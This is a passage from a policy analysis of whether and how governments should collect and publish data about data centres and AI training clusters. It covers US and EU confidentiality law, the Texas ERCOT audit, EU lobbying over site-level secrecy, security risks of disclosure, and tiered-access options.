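The law does not stop a government from demanding a report. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed trade secrets that a company had submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. A legislature that wants to publish data should therefore say so before companies submit it.

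Anyone can request records from American federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company could probably meet this test for the number of chips in its data centre, but not for facts in a public permit.

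Since 2016, an agency withholding information under the exemption has also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. The agency doesn't have to weigh that harm against the public benefit of disclosure. If it decides to release the data over the company's objections, the company can sue to stop it.

Under European law, EU institutions may withhold information to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The directive on environmental information goes further and prevents national authorities from citing commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions into the environment. Exhaust from a data centre's own turbines clearly counts as an emission. Grid electricity is a harder case, because the emissions occur at a distant power station.

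### Secrecy agreements with local authorities

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. Officials who sign may learn the company's identity, the site and the expected demand for power and water, but they can't tell residents or sometimes even other elected officials. In 2025 Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington reported that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined had such agreements.

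Officials who sign confidentiality agreements usually argue that the developer would otherwise choose another town. This is plausible while several towns are competing, but less convincing once the council has to vote on planning permission, because residents need to know a project's size before they can object to it.

A contract cannot normally override a state's public records law, so whether information stays confidential depends largely on that law's exemptions. The city of The Dalles in Oregon sued a newspaper in 2021 to avoid disclosing how much water Google's data centres used, which the city claimed was a trade secret. It dropped the case in December 2022 and released the records. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Google has since published water use for individual sites, so it evidently decided that disclosure was acceptable.

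State legislators have begun to challenge confidentiality agreements. Florida's Senate Bill 484, as introduced for the 2026 session, proposed to ban public bodies from signing agreements that restrict what they may tell the public about a potential data centre. A Wisconsin bill proposed a similar ban for local governments. Under such a ban, a company might wait longer before telling officials anything. It could still protect itself against rising land prices by first buying an option, the right to purchase the land later at a fixed price.

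### The Texas audit

Texas provides the best recent evidence of what developers will disclose to a government and to the public. By late July 2026, large customers had requested 474 GW from the state's main grid, more than five times its record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. The grid operator, ERCOT, could not tell how many of these projects developers would build.

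ERCOT already planned to check the first 250 to 300 projects in its queue, most of them data centres. The projects had requested about 200 GW in total. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott made those checks more urgent and added requirements, ordering ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit the projects. No new data centre could receive approval to connect until the audit was finished, according to HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

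He wanted information about energy and water, government aid, ownership and the effect on nearby communities. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists several exceptions to the pause, including one for data centres that have their own power and don't need the grid. A company could therefore avoid the pressure to answer by staying off the grid, as Vantage has done in Virginia.

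ERCOT published its questionnaire in September, and companies had until 12 October to reply. It had more than 250 questions in nine sections, including one on ownership and controlling interests and another on power self-sufficiency. The last section required companies to confirm that their answers were accurate. KEDT's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports 461 projects, 247 with requests for at least 75 MW and 214 with requests for between 25 and 75 MW.

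ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential but said it might publish aggregate results, according to KEDT. ERCOT would give the governor and the commission the names of projects that failed to respond. Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, told KEDT that developers would find the questions on finances and ownership "very, very intrusive". He thought the survey might drive some of them away from Texas.

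Even so, about 95 per cent of projects answered, whereas developers had failed to return earlier state surveys on water use.

ERCOT then asked for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By 3 December only six of the 461 projects (1.3 per cent) had agreed. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* and Foxhall's *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (2026) both give the figure of six.

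Chad Seely, an ERCOT executive, suspected that the coordinates were part of the problem, and ERCOT replaced them with the county name. It would not let companies choose which of the other items to release. ERCOT planned to publish the volunteers' answers in January 2027, without naming the projects that had refused.

A county name may offer less privacy than it seems to. Texas has 254 counties, so 461 projects would average fewer than two per county. Someone who knew a project's county and energy use could often match it to a permit or a news story.

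The gap between 95 and 1.3 per cent partly reflects how ERCOT asked. Companies risked their grid connection if they ignored the survey, but they risked nothing by ignoring the request to publish, and their neighbours would not learn that they had refused. Some companies may not have decided by 3 December, and others may have been willing to publish their energy use but not their coordinates or noise levels. Most of the projects were also still proposals, and location is most sensitive at that stage.

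The audit therefore shows that companies will give a government detailed information, including who owns a project, when they need something in return and expect confidentiality. It doesn't show that they would volunteer it, as Belfield hopes, that their answers were accurate, or that publication would have harmed them. The number of companies that agree to release their data with only a county name will be better evidence of how much the coordinates mattered.

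### How the EU came to keep individual sites' data secret

The EU chose to keep information about every site in its database confidential, although its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive appeared to require more openness. Under Annex VII, operators were to publish their data centre's owner, operator, municipality and performance figures, except where the law protected trade secrets or confidentiality. The database itself was to be public only "on an aggregated level".

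The detailed draft rules that the Commission circulated in December 2023 provided for publishing national and EU totals but didn't specify how officials should treat a request for one site's records. DIGITALEUROPE feared that competitors and campaign groups would use public-access laws to obtain those records. In January 2024 it proposed a clause to keep all information on individual sites confidential, even when someone requested it under those laws.

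Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, report that Microsoft proposed the same clause and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The texts support this. Article 5(5) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) classes all such information as affecting operators' commercial interests and cites the same two exemptions as DIGITALEUROPE's draft. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted authorities to erase the site data within two years, but the final regulation does not require this.

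The Commission's stated reasoning doesn't justify such a broad clause, which covers even a data centre's name and municipality. According to the regulation's introduction, everything operators report must be confidential because operators need not publish trade secrets and the database is public in aggregate. But the first reason applies only to information that really is secret, and the second concerns what the database must publish, which doesn't settle how officials should answer a request.

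The European Data Centre Association, which represents operators, noticed the conflict with Annex VII. In its *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), it called the two approaches "hard to reconcile" and expected each country to choose between them. However, Schmidt and Joyner report that in early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep site data confidential.

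Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause might violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should assess confidentiality case by case. An EU official replied that the Commission had always intended to keep the information confidential and had followed its usual practice by adopting a text that reflected the consultation.

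People close to the Commission defended the secrecy to the journalists on more practical grounds, saying that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Even with secrecy, only 36 per cent of eligible data centres had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80 per cent of their data reliable. Blueconomy's *Data center, l’Ue prepara nuove regole sui consumi* puts the preliminary figure for the third year at nearly 50 per cent.

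Texas, like the EU, promised confidentiality, but it achieved a reporting rate of 95 per cent. This was probably because Texas could withhold a grid connection, whereas EU penalties depend on each member state. Publishing the data might reduce reporting further, but a credible penalty seems to matter more than confidentiality.

Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes reporters' requests to authorities in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and to the Commission for a sample. In September 2026 the organisation filed a complaint with the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention. The committee was due to decide in November whether it could hear the case, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă*.

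The Commission had meanwhile proposed a public label for each data centre. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the label would grade energy and water efficiency from A to G. It would also distinguish renewable from nuclear energy and show whether the supply came from on-site plants, power purchase agreements or certificates. The first labels would appear by August 2027, and all other site data would remain confidential.

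Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that efficiency ratios hide how much water and power a site uses. Blueconomy reports that Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, similarly warned that a Google data centre could earn a high grade while using a gigawatt of power without disclosing it.

A site with 1,000 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.15 can earn an A while using another 150 MW for cooling and other overheads. A site with 10 MW of IT power and a PUE of 2 would get a G, although its total demand is only 20 MW. The grades correctly show which site is more efficient, but residents and grid planners also need to know how much power each site uses.

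The European Parliament and the member states could reject the label rules but not amend them. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page, urged MEPs to object to Article 5(5). On 10 November, while the rules were still under examination, the Spanish Socialist Nicolás González Casares asked in the industry committee for each site's consumption figures, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*.

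### What publication adds to an attacker's knowledge

DIGITALEUROPE also argued that figures for electricity and data traffic could show attackers which sites were strategically important. Publishing an address gives attackers little help when anyone can find the site in satellite images, and the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did not depend on a public register. Publishing a ranking of sites or an explanation of what each one does could help attackers more.

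The American grid offers a close comparison. In 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an unpublished federal analysis which found that the loss of nine important substations could black out the whole country. The newspaper did not name them. The locations of large substations are easy to find, but the list would have shown an attacker which of the thousands of substations to attack.

For a training cluster, the equivalent is the combination of site, model and dates. A spy trying to copy a model's weights would benefit from knowing where and when a run will finish. A saboteur could choose a time when the developer had no spare cluster. Belfield's four items don't include the dates, but he asks for them elsewhere on his list, so a report containing every item would be more sensitive than the cluster entry alone.

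The name of the only gas pipeline that supplies two clusters would be similarly sensitive, because it could help an attacker disable both. Personal contact details, which the EU requires for owners and operators, also belong in a private record, because publishing them would help criminals send convincing fraudulent emails to the people who run a site.

### A government file as a target

If companies report only to the government, an intruder needs to break into one system instead of many to get their information. Intruders have breached comparable files at American agencies. In 2016, hackers entered the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' results before publication. Traders who used the information made at least $4.1 million.

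In a second case, in January 2024, intruders gained access to the system in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept chemical companies' assessments of their plants' security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied any data but warned companies that this was possible. Congress had let the programme that collected the assessments lapse six months earlier, but CISA still held them.

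DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to erase data after two years would reduce this danger, but it would also prevent officials from comparing a site's figures over a longer period or investigating an old training run. A better compromise might be to keep records of annual electricity use and ownership for many years but delete chip layouts, contact details and other sensitive information once officials no longer need them.

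A register of frontier clusters could also be small. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024. Officials could keep the most sensitive details of so few companies on a computer with no network connection. This would be impractical for an energy-use survey of 1,400 data centres, but such a survey doesn't need those details.

The government already holds some of the facts in permit files and grid studies. The extra risk comes from assembling them and adding the dates and purpose of training runs. Keeping the information in separate files linked by a shared site number would make it harder for an intruder to get everything at once, but officials would need longer to combine the files when checking a declaration.

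### Ways to limit disclosure

Governments can protect sensitive facts without keeping the whole report secret. Each method makes the information less useful for some purpose.

| Method | Still possible | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Government-only access | Officials can compare a company's declarations, contact the responsible company and plan a site's defence | Residents and researchers cannot compare sites or check the officials' work |
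| Aggregation | National energy forecasts | Any check on one site, owner or training run |
| Coarser location | Regional planning and comparison of companies | Inspection, site defence and comparison with satellite images |
| Delayed release | Research, emissions totals and later public scrutiny | Public warning of a run or comment on a planned site |
| Public summary or grade | Comparison of efficiency | The scale of a site's electricity use and emissions |

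Government-only access is best suited to information about frontier training runs, since the public can do little to stop a run and an attacker might benefit from knowing about it. It is less suitable for information about energy and water use, because residents can't judge whether their town can supply a site's water if only officials know how much the site uses.

Aggregated figures protect confidentiality only if they cover enough sites. The EU publishes nothing about a category with fewer than three data centres, according to EUDCA. With two, each operator could subtract its own figure from the total to get its competitor's. A group of three is safer, but if one site dominates, the total can still reveal roughly how much it uses. If three sites use 900, 100 and 20 gigawatt-hours, the owner of the second can subtract its 100 from the total of 1,020 and learn that the largest uses at most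 920.

Aggregates can also hide gaps in the data. Antena 3 reports that the Commission's database recorded 20.7 terawatt-hours of data centre consumption in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before. Blueconomy gives an estimate of 68 terawatt-hours for European data centres in 2024, more than three times the database's 2025 total. Some of the recorded growth may therefore have come from additional sites reporting for the first time. Readers could judge this better if they could see which sites were missing.

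Delaying publication works well for commercial secrets because most of them stop being sensitive after a while. A government could publish a site's location when the company has secured the land or applied for a permit, whichever comes first. It could publish the chips and energy used in a training run a few months after the model's release, so that rivals couldn't use the figures to predict the launch date but researchers could still calculate emissions. Information that affects security needs different rules, because some of it, such as the name of a site's only gas pipeline, may remain sensitive for as long as the site operates.

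These methods can be combined in three tiers of access. For a finished site, the public could see the county or municipality, the owner's ultimate parent, the electrical capacity, and annual electricity use by physical source. A regulator would also see building coordinates, chip numbers and customers' names. Only a much smaller group would see the dates of future training runs and details of fuel supply. Companies that ask to move an item into a more restricted tier should have to give a reason and an expiry date for the restriction, or they will have little incentive to publish anything.

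Confidentiality can be a problem between business partners too. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that tenants in a shared data centre may not want to give their landlord details of their equipment. Uptime Intelligence, a research service on data centres, proposes that whoever operates the computers should report directly to the authorities under an anonymous identifier. At Abilene, for example, Oracle could report its chips and OpenAI its training run without either seeing the other's submission. However, officials at an AI regulator would need to know which company to contact, so the identifier could be anonymous only to outsiders.

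### Should governments hold the data at all?

Even if a government could store the data securely, one remaining objection is that officials may use it for purposes companies did not expect. Texas companies answered the audit under a governor who had temporarily paused grid approvals. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged a moratorium on data centres. Her administration will be able to read what the companies submitted about water use, tax breaks and ownership, and might use it to argue for restrictions.

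Voters may reasonably want the government to act on what companies disclose, but a company that expects new restrictions has a reason to answer as vaguely as it can. A law can limit the use of disclosed information to stated purposes, as American law does for EIA's statistics. A law creating a register of clusters could allow safety and security uses but forbid officials to share the records with tax authorities or with agencies that buy from competing companies. A later legislature could change those limits, so companies would still bear some risk.

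Favouritism is harder to prevent. Governments also buy and invest in AI, and an official who knows every developer's planned capacity could help a preferred company or take a job with one. Federal employees who disclose business secrets without authority can face criminal penalties. Access logs and a ban on trading in the companies' shares would help too, though an official who remembers a figure can pass it on without leaving a record.

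Companies also object to the work of reporting. At ten minutes a question, a survey of 250 questions would take about 42 hours for each project. EIA expects its new form to take just under nine hours. Belfield's cluster entry would take even less time if the developer already had the answers, but a developer that rents its chips might have to ask several other companies.

Overlapping rules may be a greater burden than any single form. DIGITALEUROPE complained that operators in Germany might have to send similar data to both national and EU authorities. A shared form would save them time, but it would also give more officials access to a single file. Agencies could instead agree on definitions and site numbers while each collected only the data it needed. A company could then copy its electrical capacity from one form to another, and an agency with no responsibility for AI models would not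 receive the dates of a training run.
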